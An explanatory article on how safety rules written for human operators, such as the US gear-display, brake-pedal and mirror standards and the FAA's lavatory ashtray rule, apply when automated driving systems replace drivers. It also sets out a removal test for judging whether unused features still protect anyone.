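# Meeting rules written for human operators with features nobody uses, when the operator is an AI

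## What does it mean to satisfy a rule with a feature nobody uses?

Rules about safety and conduct often work through the person who performs a task. Road safety regulators require car makers to fit a brake pedal, aviation authorities set how many pilots must sit in a cockpit, and a bank may require a named employee to sign a decision before it takes effect. AI systems now perform some of these tasks without such a person. Cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and software agents (programs that do multi-step computer work on their own) write code and fill in forms. Many of the older rules stay in force while regulators revise them, so a company can sometimes meet a rule's wording by keeping the pedal, the seat or the signature box even though nobody needs it for the work. How much the rule still protects people depends on what the feature originally did for them.

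A car's gear display is a small example. New vehicles in the US must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues. Under Standard No. 102, which covers transmissions, an automatic car's gear positions, their order and the one selected "shall be displayed in view of the driver" whenever the transmission can be shifted or is out of park. The wording is the same in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 102; Transmission shift position sequence* (2011) and in the text that the legal reference site FindLaw lists as current in January 2025.

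NHTSA requires the display because a driver who shifts into the wrong position, or misjudges which gear the car is in, can accelerate by accident and crash, as the agency explained in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Modernization of FMVSS No. 102* (2026), a proposal to amend the rule. It applied the same reasoning in a letter about a joystick gear selector. A traditional lever stays where the driver puts it, so its position shows the gear. The joystick returned to a position marked "X" after every selection, so NHTSA concluded that a separate visual display must show the driver the gear.

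An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does all the driving, within set conditions, without a human driver. A car that only an ADS can drive has no gear selector for a person to move. The ADS stores the gear position and does the shifting. The maker could still mount a small screen in front of the left front seat, showing the letters P, R, N and D with the current one lit. The screen would be accurate, but it would prevent no mistakes, because nobody in the car could shift into the wrong gear.

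Four terms describe this case:

- A human-operator rule is a rule whose wording takes for granted that a person performs the regulated task. The words "in view of the driver" make the gear display clause one.
- The protective purpose of a rule is the harm that its makers wanted to prevent, together with the way they meant to prevent it. For the gear display, the harm is a crash after a shifting error, and the way to prevent it is to show the driver the gear.
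- A vestigial feature is an interface, control, checkbox or step that someone keeps because a rule requires it, though nobody uses it for the task. The idle screen is one.
- Letter-level compliance means doing what the words of a rule require, whether or not this serves the rule's purpose.

The second half of the definition of protective purpose matters here because a car without a gear selector may be entirely safe from human shifting errors, but its screen does not contribute to that safety. Letter-level compliance is a neutral term, since it also applies to an ordinary family car whose gear display does protect its driver.

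Whether the idle screen meets even the letter of the rule is debatable. With no driver on board, one could argue that nothing can be "in view of the driver", that the duty lapses, or that a screen facing the usual driver's seat is enough. The same standard's clause on manual gearboxes requires a display of the shift pattern only "when a driver is present in the driver's seating position". The clause on automatics has no such condition, probably because its drafters never imagined a moving car without a driver. NHTSA's 2026 proposal would settle the question with an exception for vehicles "without manually operated driving controls". Until then, the agency expects makers to ask for exemptions (permission to depart from a rule, usually for a limited time and number of vehicles and on conditions) rather than fit equipment they regard as pointless, so the idle screen may never be sold in a car.

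Other parts of Standard 102 are useful whether a person or software drives. One forward gear has to give stronger engine braking at low speed, which slows the car equally well when software selects the gear. But the clause requiring a column-mounted lever to turn clockwise from neutral to drive matters only when a person moves the lever. A human-operator rule is thus often a single clause in a standard whose other clauses still make sense, and someone has to read the text line by line to find it. In a research project lasting several years, NHTSA examined how 81 standards could apply to new vehicle designs.

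### Backups, nominal humans and false claims

A vestigial feature is easy to confuse with a backup, but a backup must both work and have someone present who would notice the need for it and could act on it. The idle screen meets only the first condition. Most people never use the fire extinguisher in their kitchen, yet it protects them because it meets both. So does a steering wheel in a car that usually drives itself, if a passenger can take over. NHTSA's definition of manually operated driving controls follows this logic. It covers controls within an occupant's reach "regardless of whether the occupant is actively using the system", and the agency would keep every existing requirement, including the gear display, for any vehicle that has such controls.

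A nominal human is someone an organization keeps in a process to satisfy a rule, without giving them the time, information or power to change the outcome. A process can have both a nominal human and a feature nobody uses, as when an employee signs hundreds of forms a day without reading them. Unlike an unused screen, though, even a powerless employee can refuse to sign.

Complying with the letter of a rule differs from falsely claiming to comply, because the rule's words must be met. The US standard for car brakes, FMVSS 135, requires that "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control" (quoted from an official order in Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal*, 2026). A car with a working pedal that nobody presses satisfies that sentence, but a car with no pedal does not, whatever its maker certifies. US law forbids anyone to issue a certificate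 of compliance if they have reason to know it is "false or misleading in a material respect" (quoted from the same order in Lambert's *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, 2026).

A company can also take a position between the two and argue that a rule does not apply to its product at all. This may be behind the dispute over Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals that entered commercial service in Austin, Texas, in September 2026. Tesla certified that the car meets all applicable standards. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the one-page record that opened an audit, NHTSA announced that it would consider how far this certification relied on a judgment that some standards do not apply. The agency has since questioned Tesla about the gear display, among other items, as Scott reported in *NHTSA Presses Tesla* (2026). A maker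 that leaves out a pedal on the grounds that the rule does not apply is making a legal claim that may be right or wrong, whereas a maker that installs an unused pedal accepts that the rule binds it.

### Design rules and performance rules

The requirement for a foot control is a design rule, which sets what a thing must have. A performance rule sets what a thing must achieve, such as stopping within a maximum distance. An inspector can check for the foot control by looking into the footwell and pressing the pedal, but checking the stopping distance requires bringing the car up to speed, braking, and measuring how far it travels.

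Design rules tend to produce vestigial features, because a maker can satisfy them by including an object. How idle the object may be depends on the rule's exact wording. The sentence in FMVSS 135 requires that the pedal activate the brakes, so a dummy pedal with no connection to them would fail, but it does not require that anyone ever sit within reach of the pedal. A performance rule, such as a stopping distance, cannot be met with an unused part, because the part would not make the car stop sooner. The performance rule also lets the maker choose the means. An electronic command from the ADS to the brakes can be a functional equivalent of the pedal, that is, a different means that achieves what the required feature was meant to achieve.

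NHTSA has drawn roughly this line in its plans for FMVSS 135. According to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, vehicles that no human will ever drive would no longer need a hand- or foot-operated brake control but would still have to stop within the same distances.

Performance rules have their own difficulties, and the brake example shows two. First, the test procedure can assume a human operator. If the test calls for someone to press a pedal, a car without one cannot take it, however well it brakes, so the agency's plan includes alternative tests. Second, a test measures only part of what people care about. Stopping distance shows how quickly a car stops after a command to brake. Deciding when to brake was always the driver's job, and states dealt with it separately, through driving tests and licenses. NHTSA acknowledges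 that its change would ensure only that an automated vehicle can physically stop on command, and that requirements for behavior in real traffic are still in development. Keeping the pedal would not close this gap, because a pedal does not help an ADS recognize a child at the curb.

### Who decides that a vehicle complies

Under self-certification in the US, a vehicle maker declares its own compliance and the regulator checks afterwards. NHTSA says it sets the requirements, oversees the makers and investigates when a certified vehicle appears to fall short. In a letter about the gear display rule, it wrote that it "does not provide approvals of motor vehicles or motor vehicle equipment". In systems that require approval before sale, such as the European Union's for cars, an authority must examine and approve a vehicle type before the maker may sell it.

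The difference between approval before sale and self-certification matters most when a rule's wording fits a new machine badly. Under approval, the maker and the authority have to settle what "in view of the driver" means in a driverless car before the public rides in it. Under self-certification, the maker can act on its own reading, and a disagreement may surface only when the vehicles are on the road. The agency opened the Cybercab audit the day commercial service began. Outsiders may also never learn how the maker read the rule. Rivers (2026) reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that Tesla has answered the agency's questions, but its public filing is one sentence declaring the entire file confidential.

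A maker that doubts its reading of the rules can apply for an exemption instead, but an exemption can limit how many vehicles it builds. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox took that route and may build no more than 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). A company that plans to build far more has a reason to claim full compliance, either by keeping features that nobody uses or by arguing that the rules do not apply to its product. A maker that self-certifies must still exercise reasonable care before doing so, and the existing standards bind it until the agency changes them.

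### What a human-facing feature can do

"Nobody uses it" is a loose description, because people get different things out of a control, a display or a required step. There are at least seven:

1. Inform the operator: a driver glances at the fuel gauge and sees that the tank is nearly empty.
2. Let the operator act: a cook turns a knob to lower the flame.
3. Allow override: a bystander presses the red button to stop an escalator when a child's shoe gets caught.
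4. Hold attention: a car with lane-keeping assistance sounds a chime when the driver's hands leave the wheel for too long.
5. Slow the process down: a window asking "Delete these files?" gives a person a moment to notice that it is the wrong folder.
6. Leave a record: a shopper keeps the receipt and can later prove what she paid.
7. Fix responsibility on someone: a parent signs the permission slip for a school trip, and the school knows who agreed to it.

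One feature often does several of these jobs. A brake pedal lets the driver slow the car, and tapping it also overrides cruise control. A signature leaves a record, fixes responsibility, and slows the process a little because the signer has to stop to sign. When a machine takes over the task, some of these jobs may disappear while others remain, so a regulator who asks only whether anybody still operates the feature can miss which ones remain.

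For the gear display, NHTSA did consider people other than the driver. It reasoned that the current gear does not show what the vehicle will do next, so people in or around it get no inherent safety benefit from seeing it, and it asked the public to point out any safety implications it had overlooked. The reasoning seems right for a moving car. A passenger about to open the door at the end of a ride might still want to know that the car is in park, although a message that it is safe to get out would serve her better than a lit P.

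## How can one tell whether an unused feature still protects anyone?

One can test whether an unused feature still protects anyone by imagining it removed and asking which accidents or abuses would become more likely, and for whom. The answer to this removal test depends on the feature's practical effects, not the wording of the rule. NHTSA in effect put the question to the public when it proposed to drop the gear display from driverless cars.

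Telling whether an unused feature still protects anyone requires considering everyone who may be near the machine, not only its operators. In a factory that runs without operators, nobody stands at a packing line's control panel during a normal shift, but a mechanic clearing a jam needs the panel's power switch to keep the belt from starting while her arm is inside. Firefighters would want to cut the power before they spray water, and police investigating an injury would want the panel's record of when the belt last stopped. In a vehicle, a passenger who has never learned to drive may still have to open a door after a crash.

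The test removes one feature and leaves everything else in place. If a switch on the panel and a switch on the wall cut the same power, removing either one changes little, so a careless reviewer could judge each unnecessary and remove both. After every removal, the reviewer has to repeat the test on what is left.

### From hazard to harm averted

A feature that works by someone using it protects people only through a chain of events, and each link has a rate or a chance:

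- H is how often a hazard arises that the feature could address.
- P is the chance that someone is placed to use it.
- N is the chance that this person notices the hazard in time.
- A is the chance that a person who has noticed acts correctly.
- M is the harm that the feature itself causes through misuse, including accidental use.

Net harm averted = H × P × N × A − M

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driverless shuttle bus has a stop button, and that in a million trips 10 hazards arise in which a quick stop would prevent an injury. The chance that a passenger sits within reach of the button is 0.1, that she notices the hazard in time is 0.2, and that she then presses the button correctly is 0.5. The button therefore averts 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 harms per million trips. But children and shopping bags also set it off by accident, and the hard braking makes standing passengers fall,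 which causes 0.3 harms per million trips. The button occasionally prevents an injury, but overall it adds 0.2 harms per million trips.

The chain can also be used to evaluate repairs. If the bus company moved the button so that a passenger sat within reach three times as often, the button would avert 0.3 harms. It would then break even if accidental presses did not rise too, but they probably would. A hinged cover would reduce accidental presses but delay the rescuer by a second. The chance of noticing is harder to improve, since people who watch a reliable machine for hours tend to stop paying attention.

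If any one of H, P, N and A is zero, the product is zero. This is true of the gear display in a driverless car, because nobody on board can act on it. But a zero removes only the protection that comes through use. Two of the seven things a feature can do for people, leaving a record and establishing who is responsible, can work even if nobody touches the feature at the moment of danger. For example, nobody operates the paper seal on a medicine bottle, but a broken seal shows that someone has opened the bottle. The removal test therefore covers abuse as well as accidents.

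### The ashtray in a no-smoking lavatory

US law bans smoking on scheduled passenger flights, but airliners must still have an ashtray at the lavatory door. The cabin design rule, 14 CFR 25.853 (eCFR, *Compartment interiors*, as of July 2026), requires one "Regardless of whether smoking is allowed in any other part of the airplane". The preceding paragraph of the rule forbids smoking in lavatories.

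*Compartment interiors* (1965), an early version of the same rule from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required ashtrays only in compartments where smoking was allowed. In 1974 the agency ordered them for lavatory doors as well, after what it later described as numerous lavatory waste-bin fires apparently caused by smoking. A cigarette in a lavatory may also have started the fire that brought down a Varig flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in the early 1970s and killed 123 people, according to AFAR's *Why Do Airplanes Still Have Ashtrays?*. The 1974 order also called for no-smoking signs, an announcement to passengers, and inspections of the bins' doors at least every 1,000 hours of service. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Various Transport Category Airplanes* (2012) restates the order's purpose as preventing fires from smoking materials dropped into bins of paper or linen.

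The ashtray therefore exists for people who break the rule against smoking. Without it, a passenger who lit a cigarette anyway would have one fewer safe place to put it out, and might drop it in the bin full of paper towels beside her. A fire there would endanger everyone on board.

How much the risk would grow without the ashtray is less clear than the usual account suggests. The rule places the ashtray on or near the entry side of the lavatory door, in view of the cabin. That placement made sense in 1974, when passengers could walk up from their seats with lit cigarettes. To use the ashtray today, someone smoking secretly in the lavatory would have to open the door and bring the butt out in front of other passengers, while the sink is within arm's reach. The FAA also later required a smoke detector in every lavatory and a fire extinguisher in every lavatory bin, reasoning that lavatories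 are often unattended, that a door hides them, and that their ventilation carries away the smell that would warn people of smoke. The bins must contain a likely fire even when worn or misaligned. Containment can work, as it did in two lavatory bin fires that the NTSB, the US accident investigator, learned of in the summer of 1974. Both fires, on a Boeing 747 and a Boeing 727, stayed contained, and the aircraft landed safely.

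The FAA's 2012 directive also lets an airliner with one lavatory fly for ten days without its ashtray. An airliner with several lavatories may fly with up to half of its ashtrays missing, provided the airline replaces them on a schedule. The pilots' union asked for at least one working ashtray in each group of lavatories, but the agency declined because it thought the rule would be confusing. These allowances are consistent with ashtrays having only a small safety benefit, though ten days is a short exposure even to a serious risk.

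Nobody seems to have counted how many forbidden cigarettes end up in these ashtrays. The argument for keeping them is instead that an ashtray costs little, can hardly hurt anyone, and might prevent an accident that could kill everyone on board. A passenger might take it as permission to smoke, but there is a no-smoking sign next to it.

Until 2024 the FAA required that crews be able to turn off the "No Smoking" sign, even on flights where smoking was never allowed. Removing the switch would not have made an accident more likely on those flights, because crews never had a reason to turn the sign off. The switch served only people who were allowed to smoke, unlike the ashtray, which protects against people who ignore the ban. Airlines needed permission to do without the switch, and PaxEx.Aero, a trade site, reported that United requested an exemption for its A321neo jets because their signs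 stayed lit all the time. The FAA dropped the requirement in *Modernization of Passenger Information Requirements Relating to "No Smoking" Sign Illumination* (Federal Register, 2024), which cites 44 active exemptions and almost 30 years of such workarounds. The agency still allows the switch, which is useful on private flights where passengers may smoke.

### An emergency stop pressed once in ten years

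Suppose someone has pressed the packing line's emergency stop once in ten years, when the belt caught a mechanic's sleeve. Anyone who judged features by how often people use them would remove the stop.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the belt catches someone 0.1 times a year. Mechanics work in pairs, so the chance that a colleague is standing at the button might be 0.9, and the chances that he notices and that he presses it might also be 0.9 each. The button then prevents 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.07 injuries a year, which is one in roughly 14 years. An accidental press stops production for a few minutes and hurts nobody. This button is well worth having, unlike the similar one in the shuttle bus, because someone is more likely to press it when it is needed, and because a stopped belt is safe, whereas a bus that stops suddenly can injure the people inside.

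The calculation holds only if the button works. After ten years without use, a wire may have corroded unnoticed, so someone has to press the button occasionally to test it.

### Keeping a feature whose reason nobody remembers

The removal test favors people with good imaginations. A reviewer who cannot think of an accident that a feature prevents may have found a useless feature, or may simply not know enough. The English writer G. K. Chesterton warned about this in a book of 1929, in a passage that The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Lecture 57* quotes. A reformer comes upon a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser one tells him to "Go away and think" and to come back when he can say what the fence is for. The argument, now known as Chesterton's fence, runs roughly as follows:

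1. The feature is there because someone decided to put it there.
2. That person had a reason, such as a harm to prevent.
3. Someone who does not know the reason cannot judge whether it was good or whether it still holds.
4. If the reason still holds, removing the feature brings the harm back.
5. So nobody should remove the feature until they know the reason for it.

Chesterton allowed for removing a fence once someone knows why it was put up and concludes that its purpose was bad or has lapsed. Simple Justice's *Nice Fence, Mr. Chesterton* (2014), a lawyer's defense of the principle, also accepts that a fence should come down when the conditions that led to it are gone.

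A feature may be required for a reason other than safety. In 1990 the FAA gathered its requirements for cabin signs into one section so that manufacturers could find them easily. It also extended the requirement for an on-off switch to aircraft on which smoking was already prohibited, which had previously needed only a placard. The FAA chose to make this change, but it seems to have been tidying up its rules rather than responding to a hazard.

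Another weakness of the argument is that not knowing the reason for something supports caution but does not show that the thing is worth keeping. The web page *Never tear down a fence until you know why it was erected* imagines an old woman who paints a road pink because she likes pink, then dies without telling anyone. It would be absurd to keep the road pink just because nobody can ever learn her reason. Opponents of change can also exploit the demand for a reason by rejecting every reason they are given. Patheos' *Chesterton’s Fence and Frost’s Wall* describes a conservative mentor who kept changing the standard of proof for innovators.

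The ashtray also suggests that looking up a feature's original reason can mislead. A reformer who read the 1965 rule would learn that ashtrays belonged wherever people were allowed to smoke, and might conclude that a smoking ban makes them pointless, but the reason that matters now came nine years later. Features can also gain value because people come to rely on them. Simple Justice gives the example of archaic phrases in contracts, which lawyers keep because a thousand court opinions have settled what they mean.

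Chesterton's fence therefore works better as a rule about what to do first than as a veto on removal. The reviewer first looks for the reason behind the feature, and looks harder when the worst possible harm is greater. For US safety rules this search is often easy, because agencies publish their reasons when they issue a rule. If an honest search finds nothing, the reviewer decides by the removal test, preferably with a trial that the regulator can reverse. Keeping the feature in the meantime is not always safe, as the shuttle bus case showed.

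### When a regulator believes the hazard is covered

An unused feature can also do harm by giving false assurance. If a regulator counts the shuttle's stop button as protection against collisions, it may see no need for anything better. Suppose an automatic sensor would avert 4 of the 10 hazards per million trips, while the button averts 0.1. For every million trips the regulator waits, people suffer 3.9 more harms than they would with the sensor. On these invented numbers, the false assurance does 13 times as much harm as the accidental presses.

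The delay in getting a replacement counts against keeping the feature only if the feature causes it. If no better device exists, or the regulator would have waited anyway, removing the button would not bring a replacement any sooner. One way to check is to add a question to the removal test, asking whether anyone would promptly start work on a replacement if the feature were gone. If so, the feature may be delaying that replacement.

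The lavatory bins show how a regulator can guard against this mistake. The 1965 rule already required bins to have a means of containing possible fires, but fires still occurred and led to the order of 1974. After that order, the FAA surveyed the airlines' fleets to learn whether the bins could in fact contain a fire and whether the earlier corrections gave adequate safety. The smoke detectors and extinguishers came after that survey. The FAA would have had little reason to add them if it had been satisfied with ashtrays, signs and tight-fitting bin doors.

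### When nobody knows the rates

For a new kind of machine, most of the four numbers in the chain are guesses, and multiplying them compounds their errors. If each number could be off by a factor of three, the product could be off by a factor of 81 in either direction.

A quiet record is weak evidence about whether a feature still protects anyone. The single press in ten years is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere between once in about 400 years and more than once every two years. Even if people pressed a button at random moments, 0.3 times a year on average, about one decade in twenty would pass without a press. The record also leaves out every occasion when someone should have pressed the button and did not.

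A rough estimate of the hazard rate is sometimes enough. In the shuttle bus, the three chances multiply to 0.01, so the button breaks even at 30 hazards per million trips. An analyst who is sure the true rate is far below 30 can recommend removal, provided the chances and the figure for accidental harm are about right. Exemptions can provide some of the missing evidence, because they let a regulator watch machines that lack the feature. Airliners flew for decades with "No Smoking" signs that nobody could turn off before the FAA changed the rule for all of them. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* that the agency now proposes to write more of its frequently granted exemptions into the design rules for airliners.

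Even decades of exemptions may not show whether a feature prevents a rare catastrophe. Better data also would not settle how to weigh different harms. The shuttle calculation counts a passenger's bruised wrist and a pedestrian's death as one harm each. If the button bruises many passengers and saves one pedestrian in ten years, someone has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable, and passengers and pedestrians may disagree about it.

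## Why do many driverless cars still have steering wheels, pedals and mirrors?

Many driverless cars still have a driver's controls because companies convert them from ordinary cars, and US law makes it far easier to leave the controls in than to take them out. The rules require a brake pedal and mirrors. They are written as if the car has a steering wheel but do not strictly require one, and they do not require an accelerator pedal.

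Carmakers must certify that a new car meets every applicable standard, so they install any part that a standard names. FMVSS 135, a brake standard from 1995, requires a foot control for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. NHTSA assumed that every vehicle would have a human driver when it published the standard, according to *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley. FMVSS 111, on rear visibility, requires mirrors and specifies what a driver must be able to see in them, measured from the driver's eye position.

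The steering wheel has a less direct legal basis. Transport Topics' *Tesla May Add Steering Wheel, Pedals to Cybercab After All* reports that the US requires cars to have a wheel and pedals. Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA said the agency would "absolutely" consider ending steering wheel requirements for driverless cars. But a car without a wheel seems to conflict mostly with clauses about other features. The standard on electronic stability control, FMVSS 126, includes a test in which a person or machine turns a steering wheel in a set pattern. The lighting standard, FMVSS 108, requires turn signals that switch off when the steering wheel turns back. Cannon (2026), in *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*, reported that NHTSA confirmed to a trade magazine that no federal standard requires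 an accelerator.

### The letter to Google

Google was planning a car with no steering wheel or pedals, and asked NHTSA how the standards applied to it. The agency's chief counsel replied in February 2016. Because nobody in the car would be able to drive it, NHTSA would interpret "driver" in the standards to mean the self-driving system rather than anyone on board.

Treating the software as the driver helped with some clauses. A requirement to show the driver something, such as a gear display "in view of the driver", could be met by sending the software a signal. But NHTSA then needed a way to check compliance. An inspector can sit in the driver's seat and look at a display, but the agency had no procedure for testing what software perceives.

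The brake clause was harder to resolve because it requires a foot control even if the driver is software. NHTSA could interpret the words in its rule, but to remove hardware that the rule names, it would have to propose new text and take public comments. Google would therefore need an exemption or a change to the rule.

Google also argued that a wheel and pedals would make its car more dangerous, because passengers might use them to override the system. The same worry came up ten years later, when NHTSA proposed to drop the pedal requirement.

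### Why Waymo needs no exemption

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, avoided the problem by adding sensors and computers to conventional cars. Much of its fleet has consisted of Jaguar I-Pace electric cars, which Jaguar built with a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, as the standards require. Because Waymo keeps these features, it does not need permission to omit them. US law also bars car makers and repair businesses from knowingly disabling equipment that a standard requires, so a company that converts cars probably could not just remove the pedals later.

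This strategy has scaled well. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) describes Waymo as the industry leader, with service in several cities, while Zoox and Tesla are trying to catch up using cars without steering wheels. Exemptions looked unattractive for years. According to Transport Topics, NHTSA went more than two years without acting on General Motors' exemption request for the Cruise Origin, a purpose-built robotaxi, and the company eventually scrapped the vehicle.

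The rules are only part of the reason Waymo cars have these controls. No standard requires an accelerator pedal, yet the cars have one. A company that buys finished cars gets all the controls with them, and designing a new body is expensive. Human drivers also need a wheel and pedals while they supervise the software during testing. Waymo might therefore have kept most of the controls for some years even if NHTSA had dropped the requirements in 2016.

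Tesla considered adding controls to the Cybercab, which it had designed without them, but in the end left them out. The chair of its board, Robyn Denholm, said in an interview on October 28, 2025, that if the car had to have a steering wheel, "it can have a steering wheel and pedals". Her remark sounds like a plan to meet the letter of the rules, but Transport Topics also presented the change as a way to sell more cars, since people could then drive the Cybercab themselves. The wheel might go unused in a robotaxi that never leaves Tesla's fleet, but not in a car whose owner drives it on weekends.

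### From redefining the driver to asking about controls

In its later rules, NHTSA looks at whether the car has controls that a person on board could use, rather than deciding who or what the driver is, as it did in the letter to Google.

The agency introduced this test in March 2022, in a rule that adapted 13 crash-protection standards to vehicles without manual controls. The new text ran to more than 15,000 words, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. It defined "manually operated driving controls", the phrase the 2026 proposals depend on. It also excluded vehicles designed to carry no people, such as delivery pods, from the occupant-protection standards, because a seat belt in one would protect nobody. But a person in the left front seat of a robotaxi can hit the dashboard as hard as a driver could, whether or not the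 vehicle has a steering wheel.

Crash protection was in one way easier to deal with, because an occupant needs much the same protection whoever is driving. The 2026 proposals deal with equipment that helps a driver avoid a crash, so NHTSA had to decide what the equipment was for and whether anyone still needs it. In January 2026 it also asked the public to identify "vestigial" safety rules, which it compared to wisdom teeth and the appendix, and invited data or technical analysis showing that a rule has lost its purpose (Federal Register, 2026). The notice received nearly forty comments, some of them about manual controls, according to Inside Global Tech (2026).

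### The brake pedal

In a car that only an ADS can drive, the software slows the car by sending an electronic command to an actuator, a device that turns the command into force on the brakes.

It is harder to decide whether a passenger should still be able to overrule the software. She might brake for a child the sensors have missed, but she might also hit the pedal while stretching her leg on the highway and brake hard in front of a truck. Sidley describes a pedal that overrides the ADS as a potential safety risk if a passenger presses it inadvertently. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's summary, adds that a passenger might press it on purpose. Both firms describe these as possibilities and cite no incidents.

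Where NHTSA's June 2026 proposal would no longer require a brake pedal, it would require onboard equipment to activate the brakes. A car that could brake only on a remote command would not comply, presumably because it could not stop if it lost its connection.

The stopping distances would stay the same, but the test needs a new starting point for cars without a brake pedal. The measurement now begins when someone applies force to the pedal. Without a pedal, it would begin when the ADS transmits its braking command, which NHTSA regards as equivalent. A car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 meters in a tenth of a second, so the choice of starting point matters. Measuring from the command counts a slow actuator against the car but excludes the time the software takes to decide whether to brake, just as the existing test excludes a human driver's reaction time.

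NHTSA calls stopping distance the standard's "primary safety purpose" in its abstract of the proposal, and the new test would preserve that purpose. But passengers may lose the ability to stop the car, because the proposed text would let a maker remove the brake pedal without adding a stop button. In a footnote that Sidley quotes, the agency says it is "taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to tell the vehicle to stop. For now, it would handle any problem through its power to order recalls of defective vehicles, and later through standards for driving competence.

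The brake warning light must currently be visible to the driver. In a car without manual controls, NHTSA's proposal would require it to be visible from every seat, because passengers may want to know about a brake fault before they decide to ride. NHTSA also asked whether a phone notification might work better. The change would not apply to a robotaxi converted from an ordinary car, which still has its manual controls, so its warning light could still face an empty driver's seat while the passengers sit in the back. Those passengers would have less information than passengers in a car without manual controls, though the automated driving system or the company's staff may well catch the fault anyway.

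### Mirrors, wipers and defoggers

Mirrors let a driver see what is behind and beside the car, which an ADS detects with its own sensors. A passenger could still check an outside mirror for cyclists before opening her door, but few people in the back of a taxi can see anything useful in one.

Backup cameras, which FMVSS 111 also covers, show the risk of simply deleting a requirement written for drivers. In the test, the driver's screen must show cylinders placed behind the car that are roughly as tall as a small child. A child behind a reversing robotaxi is in just as much danger as one behind a family car. NHTSA's plan addresses this by setting "functional requirements pertaining to detection of the test cylinders", as Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) quotes it. The car would have to detect the cylinders instead of displaying them to a person. This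 would turn a rule about driver equipment into a performance rule for the machine, though detecting a child helps only if the car then stops.

NHTSA chose a plain exception for wipers and defoggers. FMVSS 103 and 104 exist to give the driver a clear view through the windshield, and a car without manual controls would no longer have to meet either standard. Makers could still fit wipers for passengers who like to see out, or show them the road on a screen.

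NHTSA (2026) acknowledges in its proposal that two needs remain in driverless cars. Passengers have to get out safely, so the agency would expect makers to let them see outside or warn them of hazards another way. The sensors also have to work in rain and frost, and a maker that failed to monitor them or keep them clear might be selling a defective vehicle.

However, this protection is weaker than the one it replaces. The current defroster test puts a car in severe cold, about −18 °C, and requires the system to clear 80% of the most important part of the windshield in 20 minutes and 95% of a larger area in 40. The proposal sets no such minimums for the camera lenses or laser sensors that the software relies on. A common test would be hard to write because sensors differ so much in type and position. But a regulator can measure a frosted windshield before anyone buys the car. To treat a sensor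 problem as a defect, it usually has to show that the problem creates an unreasonable risk, and by then the cars may be on the road.

### Gear display, tire placard and turn signal

The gear display is the simplest case, since it helps only someone who can shift gears. NHTSA's proposal would still let manufacturers show passengers the vehicle's direction.

The tire placard is a label that gives tire pressures and how much weight the car can carry. People who inflate a robotaxi's tires or load its luggage still need this information. The placard is in the same group of proposals only because FMVSS 110 places it on the "driver's side". NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a change to a single section that would put the label on the left when the vehicle has no driver's side. Deleting every requirement that mentions a driver would remove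 this useful label.

A self-canceling turn signal protects people outside the car. A driver who forgets to switch the signal off after a corner can mislead someone waiting to pull out, so the rule requires the steering wheel's rotation to cancel it. An automated driving system can end the signal when it completes the turn, without a steering wheel. This would protect people on the road as well or better, since the wheel sometimes does not turn far enough to cancel the signal after a lane change.

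The lighting proposal of October 2026 would let the ADS control both turn signals and hazard lights, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确*, 2026). This seems enough for turn signals, but people need hazard lights most when a car has broken down. If the computer has failed, it may be unable to turn them on, and a police officer standing beside the car would want a switch.

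The same proposal would let makers fit cyan lamps as a signal to people outside the car, according to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*. The lamps would light up only when nobody is expected to watch the road, so a pedestrian could trust that a cyan light means the software is driving. Because the lamps would be optional, the pedestrian could not conclude from the absence of a cyan light that a person is driving.

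### Which changes are final

By early December 2026, NHTSA had issued proposals for six standards, but none had become a final rule. The table lists these proposals, the 2022 rule, and the standards the agency plans to revise next.

| Standard | Change for vehicles without manual controls | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 13 crash-protection standards | Adapts seating and occupant rules | Final, March 2022 |
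| 102, transmission | Drops the gear display | Proposal, March 2026 |
| 103 and 104, defogging and wipers | Drops both standards | Proposal, March 2026 |
| 110, tires | Puts the placard on the left | Proposal, April 2026 |
| 135, brakes | Drops the pedal, keeps stopping distances | Proposal, June 2026 |
| 108, lighting | Lets the ADS control signals; allows cyan lamps | Proposal, October 2026 |
| 111, rear visibility | Requires detection of test objects | On the agenda |
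| 126, stability control | Removes the assumption of a steering wheel | On the agenda |
| 201 and 208, occupant protection | Revisits sun visors | On the agenda |

NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency's engineers and lawyers were working on final versions and that he hoped to issue them soon, IT之家 reported on December 3. The existing text applies in full until the agency issues them.

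Even if all six proposals became final, a car without a steering wheel or mirrors would still be subject to FMVSS 111 and 126. This matters to companies designing cars now, because one overlooked clause can keep a control in the vehicle after NHTSA has removed every other reason for it.

### Who still uses the controls?

There is a good case that the wheel and pedals in a converted robotaxi are still useful, because people other than the passenger need them to move the car. Depot staff have to move cars to chargers, through the wash and onto repair lifts. If a car's main sensor fails, it may be unable to drive itself, and a technician can use the steering wheel to get it off the road without waiting for a tow truck. Firefighters may need to move a car parked across a hydrant.

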